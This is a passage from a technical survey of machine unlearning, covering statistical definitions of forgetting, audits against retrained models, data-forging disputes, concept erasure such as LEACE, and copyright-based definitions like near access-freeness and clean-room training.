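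The 5% does not include the computation needed to fit the datamodels, for which Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 image classifiers. The unlearning improved little towards the upper end of that range. An influence-function method that used a thousandth of the computation also worked, though less well. Even a thousand training runs would be infeasible for a large language model, so a developer would have to rely on estimates like those that scored 0.46 on GPT-2.

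The later paper *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) supports their diagnosis of the older methods. It applied the same measure to forget sets chosen the same way and found that methods that raise the loss on the forget set failed. It identifies statistical dependence between the forgotten and the remaining data as a likely cause.

A model trained to match a retrained model's outputs may still have traces of the deleted data in its weights. In experiments on language and arithmetic in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained a model that had seen the unwanted data to match the outputs of one that had not. When they then fine-tuned both on that data, the first model learned it significantly faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, did not have this advantage, so the faster relearning probably came from what remained in the first model's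 original weights.

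## Being statistically indistinguishable from a retrained model

Ginart and colleagues required an unlearned model to come from exactly the same distribution as a retrained one. For deep networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain, at least in part. Most definitions therefore require only that the two distributions be so close that nobody who examines a model can reliably tell which one it came from.

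### The definition and a worked number

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, call this (ε, δ)-unlearning, where ε and δ are small numbers that set how close the distributions must be. The unlearning algorithm U receives the trained model, the forget set and the corpus. It meets the definition if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

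Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

R can stand for any property a model might have. Suppose it is answering a certain question correctly, and 30% of retrained models can do this because the remaining data contain some clues. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the first line allows at most 0.30 × 1.105, or 33.2%, of unlearned models to answer correctly, and the second requires at least 0.30 / 1.105, or 27.1%. A method therefore fails if its models always answer correctly or if they never do. When retrained models have some competence, unlearned models must have about as much, so training a model to refuse every such question does not meet the definition.

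δ allows rare failures of any size. A method that retrained properly 99 times in 100, and otherwise returned the original model untouched, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a guarantee that the distribution of an algorithm's results would hardly change if one person joined or left the dataset. Guo and colleagues point out that if the training algorithm is differentially private, a developer can delete a patient's data without changing the model, because the distributions of A(D) and A(D∖{x}) are already close. Private training isn't necessary, though, since retraining satisfies the definition even when the original model had memorized every patient. Private training also usually makes the model much less accurate.

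The definition can cover everything the developer stores or only what other people can see. The deletion method of Neel and colleagues shows the difference. Its proof applies to models whose loss has a single lowest point, not to deep networks. After a deletion, the method takes a few training steps on the remaining data, which bring the weights within a known distance of the new lowest point. It then adds enough random noise to hide differences of that size, and the developer publishes the result. In some versions, the developer also keeps the weights from before the noise as a better starting point for the next deletion. In that case, only the published weights satisfy the definition. Neel and colleagues call an algorithm "perfect" if everything it stores satisfies the definition.

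With language models, researchers often compare only what the models write. Yoon and colleagues describe this as measuring distance in "behavior space", after fixing a distribution of prompts and a rule for choosing tokens. If the weights are close in the sense of the definition, so is anything computed from them, including the outputs. But close outputs do not imply close weights, and comparing outputs covers only the chosen prompts.

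### Trying to tell the models apart

In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) turned the definition into a test for a public competition with 1,121 teams. The teams received a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, and had to remove the influence of some of the people it had been trained on within about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

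The organizers produced many unlearned and many retrained models with different seeds, and an attacker guessed which kind each one was. If the definition holds with δ = 0, the attacker's error rates must satisfy

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 and FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1

where FPR is the share of unlearned models that the attacker takes for retrained ones, and FNR is the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones. Suppose these are 10% and 20%. The second inequality then requires e^ε to be at least 8, so ε is at least 2.08. With an ε that large, something that 10% of retrained models do could be something that 80% of unlearned models do.

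Networks have too many weights to compare directly, so the attacker looked at one number for each photograph in the forget set, based on the model's confidence in the correct answer. The organizers tried many rules for separating the two groups of models and kept the most successful one for each photograph, because a weak attacker might fail even when the groups differ. Even so, this method can only show that ε is at least a certain size, since a better attacker might separate the models more reliably.

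The comparison also requires too many models. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from 33.2% on a single question, with the gap equal to two standard errors, takes about 1,700 models of each kind. Using the models' confidence instead of counting right answers reduces the number, but nobody will retrain a large language model even a hundred times for this.

Membership inference attacks are a test that takes less computation. Under the definition, an unlearned model should score about the same as a retrained one, though researchers often mistakenly treat a lower score as better. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one class of images from a classifier. The membership inference score was 81.1% for the original model and 26.3% for a retrained one, while two unlearning methods brought it below 5%. Scores that far below the retrained model's are evidence that the methods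 failed.

Passing the test does not guarantee privacy either, because the usual definition does not cover what the versions of a model before and after a deletion reveal together. Neel and colleagues note that an attacker who sees both can sometimes infer more about the deleted person than if the deletion had never happened.

### The same weights from different data

A regulator usually has only one model to examine. If that model answers the question correctly, it may be one of the 30% of retrained models that do, or it may never have forgotten anything.

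Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, make the stronger claim that training with or without certain data can lead to the same weights. At each training step, the program averages the slopes of the loss over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. In the one-number model of blood pressure from the discussion of influence functions, the slope for a patient with blood pressure x is θ − x. A batch of patient 17, at 160, and another patient at 120 has an average slope of θ − 140, as does a batch of two other patients at 150 and 130. Both batches move θ by the same amount, so the resulting model doesn't show whether patient 17 was in the batch.

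Thudi and colleagues call such a substitution forging. They prove that, for the usual way of training networks, close substitutes exist under fairly general conditions when the batches are large enough. A developer could use them to fake a training record. An auditor might ask for a log of every intermediate version of the model and the batch that led to the next, then repeat the steps to check them. The developer could replace each batch containing patient 17 with a forged one, without changing the weights, and the log would then show a model that had never trained on her data.

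They conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm and that nobody can establish it from the weights. Differential privacy is similar, because a single published statistic does not show whether a private algorithm produced it.

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues later disputed how practical forging is. They found conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given training step, and these conditions held at every step they sampled. They also argued that an auditor repeating a step should accept no error, since computer arithmetic is deterministic.

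Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider it too strict to require that a log reproduce exactly. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so even an honest log won't always reproduce exactly. They measured these errors and found that existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, which an auditor could easily detect. They also showed that infinitely many batches may give exactly the right slope if the inputs can be any numbers. Finding one made of valid images, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and proper labels, is much harder, and they conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes verifying unlearning with cryptographic proofs, including defences against two known kinds of forging.

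If forging is impractical, a complete log is good evidence of what a model trained on. Baluta suggests that courts could use a test for unforgeable steps in disputes between artists and AI companies. The test requires the company's training records, so it can't help someone who has only the finished weights. The forging argument therefore shows that no one can tell from one set of weights alone that a model was never trained on S. It does not refute (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares the distributions that two specified algorithms produce. Someone still has to check, though, that the developer ran the specified algorithm.

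### The order of training

A language model usually goes through several stages of training on different data, and the order of the stages affects the result. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects unlearning methods that use only the gradients of the loss on the forget set. These methods are popular because they avoid going back over the rest of the corpus.

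One theorem concerns linear regression models with more weights than they need. Two such models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with different weights. A developer then applies gradient ascent to both, repeatedly changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. The difference between the models' predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one of them can stay close to any given retrained model.

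If a model has a single weight θ and its loss on the forget set is (θ − y)², a gradient ascent step of size η changes θ to θ + 2η(θ − y). When two such models each take this step, the difference between their weights grows by a factor of 1 + 2η. With η = 0.05 it grows by 10% per step, so a difference of 0.01 becomes more than 1 after 50 steps. The growth doesn't depend on the source of the difference, so a difference due to random seeds would grow in the same way.

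The researchers then tested five Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about the invented authors in TOFU, mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, chosen only to study the effect of order. The researchers trained four versions of each model, placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other stages in the same order. They then applied the same unlearning procedure to every version.

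The resulting loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20% depending on when the model had learned the refusals. Unlearning was almost always slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last.

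Training order also affected how far the forgetting generalized. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of each unsafe answer and then unlearned one of them. The other wording also became unlikely for two of the six training orders, but not for the other four.

Yu and colleagues did not compare any of these models with a retrained one. They argue instead that models which diverge from each other cannot all match the same target. The main experiment had only one target, because removing the refusals leaves every version with the same three stages in the same order. The divergence is therefore evidence against the unlearning methods rather than the reference. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also measured how much retrained models vary with the seed. Yu and colleagues say their results do not cover methods that use the retain set, prepare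 for deletion during training, or come with a certified guarantee.

The theorem does matter for the reference when the order of the remaining data can also vary. Retraining on dataset A and then B gives a different distribution of models than retraining on B and then A, so "the model retrained without S" is ambiguous unless the training algorithm specifies the order. The obvious choice is the order the developer originally used. Each model then has its own reference, which removes the ambiguity. But the distance between two references is fixed, while gradient ascent keeps moving the unlearned models apart, so at least one of them must eventually fail to match its reference.

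### Tests with real retrained models

Small models are quick enough to retrain many times, and in 2026 several researchers used them to check unlearning against models that had actually been retrained without the data. Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, trained models to rank S&P 500 stocks by how much their prices would fluctuate over the next five days. In the study's scenario, the licence for one year of data has expired. Retraining took between 3 and 18 minutes, so Ye could make 3,200 pairs of models, one trained on everything and the other without some of the data.

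In one case, a model that had never trained on data from 2020 still ranked that year's stocks almost as well as one that had. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.51 with the true ones, compared with 0.55 for the model trained on 2020. Most of the skill came from training on other years, even though 2020 was the year of the COVID-19 crash.

One existing unlearning method tries to make predictions for the deleted data look like random noise. As Ye applied it more strongly, the correlation for 2020 approached zero, moving the models away from the retrained model's 0.51. The models also got worse on 2024, a year nobody had asked to delete, where the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.42.

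Ye tried four methods on each of three useful model designs. Only one of the twelve combinations stayed close to retraining in all four test periods. That combination's method raised the loss on the deleted year up to a fixed threshold, which happened to lie between the losses of the original and retrained models. For calmer years the same threshold would have been too high, and Ye could learn this only by retraining.

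An audit may also detect little difference between a model trained on some data and one retrained without it. Ye compared ten models trained on a year's data with ten retrained without it. The two groups were often clearly separated on the crash year, but their losses overlapped a lot on calm years, even though the deletion was exact. So if an audit finds no trace of the data, the developer may have deleted it, or the model may have barely memorized it.

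Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, did a similar study in which they taught language models of up to 1.7 billion weights two sets of invented facts, then tried to remove one set. Their reference models went through the same training without the facts to be forgotten. For one model in each of five families, they trained the reference three times to see how much it varied. The 90th percentile of the differences in loss on individual facts ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats (the units of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms), with a median of 0.93. A difference of 0.93 nats means that one retrained model gives an answer about 2.5 times the probability that another does. Yang and Yeung treat this variation as a noise floor, since it makes no sense to require an unlearned model to be closer to a retrained one than retrained models are to each other.

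Basing the test on each family's noise floor is sensible, but it makes a noisy reference easier to match. Of 820 unlearned models, 38 passed such a test, and 29 of those were Qwen models, whose references varied most. When Yang and Yeung applied the strictest family's tolerance to all the models, only 4 passed. Fixed limits that ignored the reference worked even less well. Under one such test, the retrained model itself passed in only 1 of 45 cases.

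Some unlearned models closely matched the reference on the phrasings used in training but not on new paraphrases. On those, their loss on the supposedly forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, which means they gave the answers about 17 times the probability. Yang and Yeung also tried a crude trick that left a model's knowledge intact and lowered its scores for the answers it was supposed to forget by a fixed amount. The model passed every test of its outputs in 12 of 45 cases, although a little further training would have brought the answers back.

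Researchers who cannot retrain a model might instead use facts that the model never learned as the reference. This worked fairly well for the invented facts, but not for TOFU. A model retrained without some of the authors in TOFU had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on questions about them, compared with about 8 on new questions, because the remaining data revealed a lot about what the answers would look like. A test based on the new questions rejected every unlearned model. Yang and Yeung prove that, under certain assumptions, no rule can reliably choose a good unlearned model if the available measurements do not show whether the remaining data imply the forgotten facts. A retrained model is therefore hardest to replace when the forgotten facts can be inferred from the remaining data.

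Yong and colleagues retrained ten image classifiers without one class and compared models' activations in the layer just before the output. They used a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. On images from the removed class, pairs of retrained models mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.84. An unlearning method called SSD got every image from the removed class wrong and 97% of the others right, much like retraining, but its average similarity to the retrained models was only 0.60. A method called Amnesiac did equally well on outputs but scored 0.09. All seven unlearning methods fell outside the normal range for retrained models on most or all of six measures. Another retrained model, held out as a check, was within the range on five measures, and its result on the sixth was inconclusive.

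Yong and colleagues also prove that models with identical outputs can have different internal activations. For example, you can double every activation in a layer and halve the weights applied to them without changing the outputs. Many other changes have the same effect, so an internal difference is not by itself evidence of remaining knowledge. The evidence is stronger because the study compared the unlearned models with ten retrained ones, and some of the unlearned models relearned the removed class faster than the retrained models did. Still, the study used image classifiers and removed a whole labelled class, which is much easier to define than most concepts.

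### Choosing the reference model

The researchers in these experiments could retrain the models because they had decided exactly what to leave out. This took some thought even for a calendar year. Ye points out that the price change on one day in March 2020 can enter the training data in several ways. It is part of the five-day periods that the model learns to predict, and part of the 64-day histories from which it predicts later periods. It can also affect averages calculated over several days, and it may have influenced the developer's choice of settings. Removing 2020 from the histories as well as the predictions meant deleting 25% more training examples, and it changed the retrained model and therefore the measured effect of having trained on 2020. A licence that requires only that the developer stop using the 2020 data does not determine which of these retrained models is the reference.

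The choice matters much more for concepts. Triantafillou and colleagues allow the same measure of closeness for removing a list of examples, where the reference is A(D∖S), and for removing a concept, where the reference is A(D∖S-full).

Suppose image generators retrained without 20 of the painter's pictures imitate her style in 60% of attempts, and those retrained without all 2,000 do so in 5%. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, matching the first group requires a rate between 55.8% and 63.8%. (The limits are tighter than 60% divided or multiplied by 1.105 because the definition also applies to the 40% of attempts that fail.) Matching the second requires a rate between 4.5% and 5.5%. No generator can match both groups, and the inequalities do not determine which one it should match. If a developer reports only that ε is 0.1, the painter cannot tell whether the generator will imitate her in most attempts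 or in about one out of twenty.

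## Being far from the concept's distribution

The painter may only want a generator's pictures to be unlike hers, regardless of how closely the generator resembles a retrained one. Some definitions measure this distance directly, either in the training data or in a model's activations, and need no retrained model for comparison.

### Far from one distribution and close to another

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, represent the unwanted material by a probability distribution p₁ and the material to keep by another, p₂. The developer edits the dataset, and p is the distribution of the result. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

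KL(q‖p) = the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over examples x drawn from q

This is the extra loss from predicting examples of q with the probabilities that p gives them, instead of q's own. At a divergence of 1 nat, p gives a typical example of q about 37% of the probability that q does. The edited data satisfy (α, ε)-distributional unlearning if

KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε

so they must be far from the unwanted distribution and close to the other. (This ε is unrelated to the one that measures closeness to a retrained model.)

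The two requirements can conflict. Suppose each distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means. Put p₁ at 0 and p₂ at 1.41, so that the divergence between them is 1. To reach α = 4, the edited data must lie at least 2.83 from p₁. The nearest such point to p₂ is 2.83, which is 1.41 beyond it, so ε is 1. If p₂ is at 0.71 instead, the divergence between p₁ and p₂ is only 0.25. The edited data must still lie at 2.83, which is now 2.12 from p₂, and ε rises to 2.25. In general, the lowest possible cost is

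ε = (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))², for α ≥ KL(p₁‖p₂)

A given amount of removal does more damage when the concept overlaps more with what the developer wants to keep. An α up to KL(p₁‖p₂) does no damage, because p can equal p₂. Deleting the whole concept set gives p = p₂, so any higher α requires more removal than never having trained on the concept would achieve.

Allouah and colleagues also prove that if a model predicts the edited data as well as possible, its loss is at least α above the lowest achievable on p₁ and at most ε above the lowest achievable on p₂. These bounds hold for a model of whole examples. For a model that predicts a label from an input, or a picture from a caption, one must first subtract the part of each divergence that comes from the inputs alone.

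### How much the developer has to delete

The method is meant to save work by deleting only some of the unwanted examples, starting with those least like the data to be kept. When the unwanted and kept data followed bell curves half a standard deviation apart, deleting 18% of the unwanted examples in this order had half the effect of deleting all of them. Random deletion had to remove 65% to have the same effect. When the curves were five standard deviations apart, the method had to remove 50%, and random deletion still had to remove 65%.

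Savings on real data were smaller. To halve a classifier's success on the unwanted examples, Allouah and colleagues had to delete 85% of the profane comments in one dataset, 75% of the spam in a set of text messages, and 50% of the cats in a set of small photographs. Random deletion required 100%, 90% and 80%, respectively. Performance on the remaining data hardly changed in the spam and cat experiments. The abstract of the published version, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2026), reports savings of 15–82% compared with full removal.

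These tasks are very small. The text classifiers were simple formulas based on word frequencies, and the image classifier was a small network trained for ten passes over the data. A comment counted as profane if it contained any of five swear words, so finding the unwanted examples was trivial. Halving is also a weak standard, because a generator that imitates the painter half as often as before has still learned her style. The classifier kept catching about 88% of profane comments until most of the profane examples had been removed from its training data.

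### Replacing the divergence with a test

*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) defines the distance between two distributions by how well a test can tell them apart. The test sees one example and must decide whether it comes from the edited data or the unwanted distribution. A false alarm is calling an edited example unwanted, and a miss is calling an unwanted example edited. The edited data is far enough from the unwanted distribution if, at every false-alarm rate, the best test misses no more often than it would when distinguishing two bell curves α standard deviations apart. The edited data must also be at least as hard to tell from the data to be kept as two bell curves ε standard deviations apart are to tell from each other.

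With α = 2, ε = 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best test misses at most 36% of the unwanted examples but at least 87% of the examples to be kept.

In different units, the same trade-off for bell curves Δ standard deviations apart is a straight line, α = Δ + ε. In the first example above, this gives 2.83 = 1.41 + 1.41.

The new definition is stricter about distance. Suppose the edited distribution p is identical to the unwanted distribution p₁ except that it lacks the 1% of pictures that carry a signature. KL(p₁‖p) is then infinite, because p assigns those pictures zero probability, so the older removal condition holds for every α. But the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate still misses 94% of the unwanted pictures, so the edit fails the new definition, which is based on hypothesis testing. Pandey and Kulkarni prove that meeting their definition implies meeting a corresponding version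 of the older one. Their definition also limits the change in the average of any bounded score. They work out the trade-off for other kinds of data too, including counts of how often a word appears in a text.

Pandey and Kulkarni's paper is purely theoretical, and its results for actual deletion methods are less encouraging than the straight line. For the two methods of Allouah and colleagues, Pandey and Kulkarni can guarantee only an α below Δ, because the unwanted examples that remain pull the average back towards p₁. In their bounds, selective deletion beats random deletion only if the distributions are far enough apart and the developer deletes at least about half of the unwanted examples. Allouah and colleagues, however, found the largest savings when the distributions were close. The bounds may be loose, so the experiment is probably the better guide to how the method behaves on bell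 curves. Pandey and Kulkarni also acknowledge that someone must already have labelled the unwanted examples, which may be difficult in practice.

### Erasing a concept from a model's activations

Concept erasure edits a trained model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, rather than the data. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) consider linear predictors, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. The activations carry no linearly readable information about a concept if no such predictor can predict it better than always giving the same answer. Researchers call this linear guardedness.

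Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear reader can do no better at predicting the concept than one that ignores the activations exactly when the average activations are the same for examples with and without the concept. One half of the proof is simple. A linear reader's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activations, so if these are equal, both groups get the same average output. Under the usual loss functions, the reader cannot reduce its loss by varying its output around that average.

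Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. They used it to remove gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then only guess the gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Removing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of a language model did far more damage. The loss of a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions had no visible effect. Three of four Pythia models did worse than if they had ignored the context and predicted each token from its overall frequency. As with the bell curves, removing a concept on which everything else depends did a lot of damage.

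A nonlinear reader may still find an erased concept. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, and the concept is present when they are equal. The examples with the concept, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average (0, 0), and so do the examples without it, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). LEACE therefore changes nothing, and no linear reader can do better than chance. But multiplying the two activations gives 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear and could learn to do this. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear reader without destroying other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

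### Does a style have a distribution?

One advantage of representing a style as a distribution rather than a list of pictures is that a distribution can give probability to pictures the painter never made. But someone still has to estimate it from the pictures she did make, which show her subjects as well as her style. If she mostly painted harbours, a developer could move the data away from p₁ by deleting other people's pictures of harbours. The developer must also decide whether her teacher's pictures belong to p₁ or p₂. If they belong to p₂, the two distributions overlap more and removal becomes harder.

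A worse problem is that her pictures are so rare that the corpus can meet the definition before anyone deletes anything. Suppose the corpus has two billion pictures, of which 2,000 are hers, and the captions name her on all of those and no others. Her pictures are then a millionth of the corpus. The corpus gives each of them a millionth of the probability that p₁ does, so KL(p₁‖p) is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The divergence from everyone else's pictures is about a millionth of a nat. The corpus therefore meets the definition with α = 13, even though a generator that learned it perfectly would imitate her whenever a user typed her name.

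This doesn't contradict the guarantee about loss. All of the 13.8 nats come from the rarity of captions that name her. A generator receives the caption as its input, so that contribution has to be subtracted, which leaves zero. The hypothesis-testing version hardly helps, since a tester could tell a random picture in the corpus from one of hers with almost no errors. The developer could instead compare only pictures whose captions name her, but the material to keep contains no such pictures, so someone would have to decide what a generator that had never heard of her should draw when asked for her work.

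For the pathogen, a few dozen papers give a rough distribution of texts about the technique. A model may predict the prose of those papers badly and still have learned the one step that matters, or describe it in words that no paper would use. The guarantee also concerns a model that has learned only the edited distribution, whereas a capable model may infer the technique from other biology. Concept erasure is also hard to apply here because it needs examples labelled as having the concept or not. Labelling is easy for nouns but hard for a laboratory method made up of many ordinary steps. Belrose and colleagues say that researchers still need to test erasure throughout a model on concepts much narrower than parts of speech.

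### Going further than ignorance

A model can be far from a concept's distribution without being ignorant of the concept, because the definition sets no upper limit on KL(p₁‖p). If the true answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" and p₁ always gives that answer, the divergence is log(1/p(yes)). A model with no idea gives "yes" a probability of 50%, so its divergence is 0.69. To reach α = 4, a model must give "yes" a probability of at most 1.8%. Such a model is confidently wrong, and its responses would reveal the correct answer, as would those of a model that has learned to avoid it.

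The bell curves show the same effect. Suppose the painter's pictures average 0 on some scale of colour and other people's average 1.41. The smallest edit that satisfies α = 4 moves the average of the generator's pictures to 2.83, which is further from hers than the average of ordinary pictures is. An observer who compares the generator's pictures with ordinary ones can tell which side hers are on, and can calculate her average exactly if the developer has published α. Deleting only her pictures would move the generator's average no further than 1.41. To move it past that point, the developer would also have to delete ordinary pictures that resemble hers, or use an unlearning method that keeps pushing the model away from her pictures.

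A defender of the definition can set α to KL(p₁‖p₂) and add an upper limit. This is sensible, but it returns to using the data without the concept as the target, much as Triantafillou and colleagues do.

Linear erasure can overcorrect too. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of the others, and that a collapsed lung raises some activation from 0 to 1. The activation then averages 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for those without, so even a model that has never learned what a tube looks like would fail the test of linear guardedness.

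To pass the test, the activation could keep its response to collapsed lungs only if it were lower for patients with a tube than for others with the same diagnosis. If this difference were the same for both diagnoses, it would be 0.6. A linear probe given the diagnosis could then use the difference to detect the tube. He and colleagues prove more generally that when a task and a concept are associated, erasing the concept across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept linearly readable among examples with the same task label.

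After LEACE, an ordinary attack on the X-ray activations predicted chest tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did, so a hospital might have considered the activations safe to share. But the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The experiment with BERT had a similar result. Erasing gender reduced the difference between men and women in how often a classifier recognized their profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but the difference rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the erased activations. The activations must therefore still have differed between men and women in the same profession.

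He et al. propose making the averages equal within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, a linear classifier regained most of the accuracy it had lost under LEACE, without much more leakage among patients with the same diagnosis. This method comes closer to never having learned about the tube, because the activations can still reveal whatever the diagnosis implies about it. However, the hospital has to choose the task in advance, and a general-purpose image generator or chatbot has no single task.

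## Styles and people, and comparison with a model that had no access

Under US copyright law, a painter who sues over a generated picture has to show that the defendant had access to one of her pictures and that the new picture is substantially similar to it. She does not have to describe the distribution of her work. It is lawful to create much the same picture independently, without having seen hers. Several definitions adapt this rule to generative models. They are based on what a model without access to the work would have produced, and most compare outputs, not weights.

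### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, start by assigning a "safe" model to every copyrighted work C in the corpus. This model, safe_C, has trained without access to C. The obvious choice is a model retrained without C. A model p is then k-near access-free if, for every work C and every prompt x,

Δ(p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k

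Δ measures how far apart two distributions are. One of their two main choices is the largest value of log₂(p(y|x)/safe_C(y|x)) over all the outputs y that p can produce, which makes k a number of bits. It follows that

p(near-copy of C | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(near-copy of C | x)

Suppose a generator that never saw a certain painting would produce something substantially similar to it once in a billion attempts. A generator with k = 10 does so at most 1,024 times in a billion, or about once in a million.

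Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the corpus into two halves, train a model on each, and combine the two models. In a simple example, one half contains a painting of a harbour, the other contains a painting of a church, and each model reproduces its own painting half the time. The rest of the time, both models produce ordinary pictures with the same probabilities. The combined model gives each picture the smaller of its two probabilities, then scales everything up so that the total is 1. The harbour has a probability of 50% in one model and zero in the other, so the combined model never produces it, and the same is true of the church. Every ordinary picture becomes twice as likely as in either original model, so k is 1. The method relies on each painting being in only one half of the corpus.

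Near access-freeness limits only what a model produces. A model whose weights encoded the entire corpus could satisfy it, as long as the model never output the copyrighted works. Satisfying it might not be enough in court. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that if the law treats a model as containing a copy of a work, everyone who copies the weights also copies the work, which would be a serious problem for developers who publish their weights.

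### Too strict and too lenient

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that closeness to a model without access is the wrong test for infringement. The test is too strict because copyright law allows, and even encourages, later authors to draw on earlier works. Anyone may use ideas, facts and methods, and even some protected expression. The rap group 2 Live Crew copied much of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the US Supreme Court accepted the result as parody. A model that had never seen Orbison's song would almost never write that parody, so a model that has to stay close to it would almost never write it either.

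Choosing a safe model for the song that was trained on it but uses it only in lawful ways doesn't fix this if the safe model for even one other work was trained without the song. That model gives the parody almost no probability, and the final model must do the same because it has to be close to the safe models for all the works.

The test is also too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model through other works. Andy Warhol made 16 pictures from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, although she had agreed to only one. A model trained on Warhol's pictures could infringe her copyright without having had access to the photograph. Vyas and colleagues do say that a safe model should omit everything that shares the work's protected content, but doing so requires someone to find all of that material.

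### The clean room

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, but still wants a condition sufficient to prevent infringement. Such a condition may be too strict but must not be too lenient. Cohen proves that near access-freeness is too lenient even for word-for-word copying.

In one proof, the safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1, and a second model answers prompt number i with the i-th bit of its training corpus. Each of the second model's answers is only twice as likely as it would be from the safe model, so k is 1. But a user who sends 8,000 prompts can recover a 1,000-character passage exactly.

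The other proof uses a single prompt to show that the method of taking the smaller probability can fail. In it, a training program files every work under a description of its ideas, and the trained model returns the work when a prompt matches the description. Someone asks for rhyming advice about going through life, which describes Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* without quoting it. The model trained on the half with the book returns it with certainty. The other model gives every text, including the book, a tiny probability. The book is then the only output that both models give a nonzero probability, so after scaling up, the combined model returns it every time. The bound on k still holds, but k is so large for this prompt that the bound is useless.

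Nobody trains generators like this, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may offer useful protection in practice. The proofs show only that the definition does not guarantee protection.

Cohen's replacement is named after clean-room design, in which a company building a compatible product gives its engineers a specification but no access to the original product, so that any resemblance is independent creation. For a copyrighted work c, let scrub(D, c) be the training corpus D without c or anything derived from it, such as copies and adaptations. A user is β-blameless if, for every c, the user would have probability at most β of producing something substantially similar to c, or to any other copyrighted work missing from the corpus, when working with a model trained on scrub(D, c). Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model copies a copyrighted work with probability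 at most κ.

This covers everything the user does, including sending thousands of prompts or describing a book's ideas. Warhol's pictures are removed from the corpus along with the Goldsmith photograph he based them on. Someone who pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it back is not blameless, because a model trained on the scrubbed corpus would have returned it too.

Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if at most one item in the corpus stems from any given copyrighted work. With N such works behind the corpus, the guarantee is

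κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

where ε and δ are the parameters of the private training. For ε = 5, δ = 0 and N = 200,000, κ is about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one-in-ten risk of copying, which requires a β of about 3 in a billion. A famous novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen's own figures, roughly 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, seem to leave out the factor e^ε.) Cohen guesses that a careful user can achieve something between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee may just cover the toast but not the novel.

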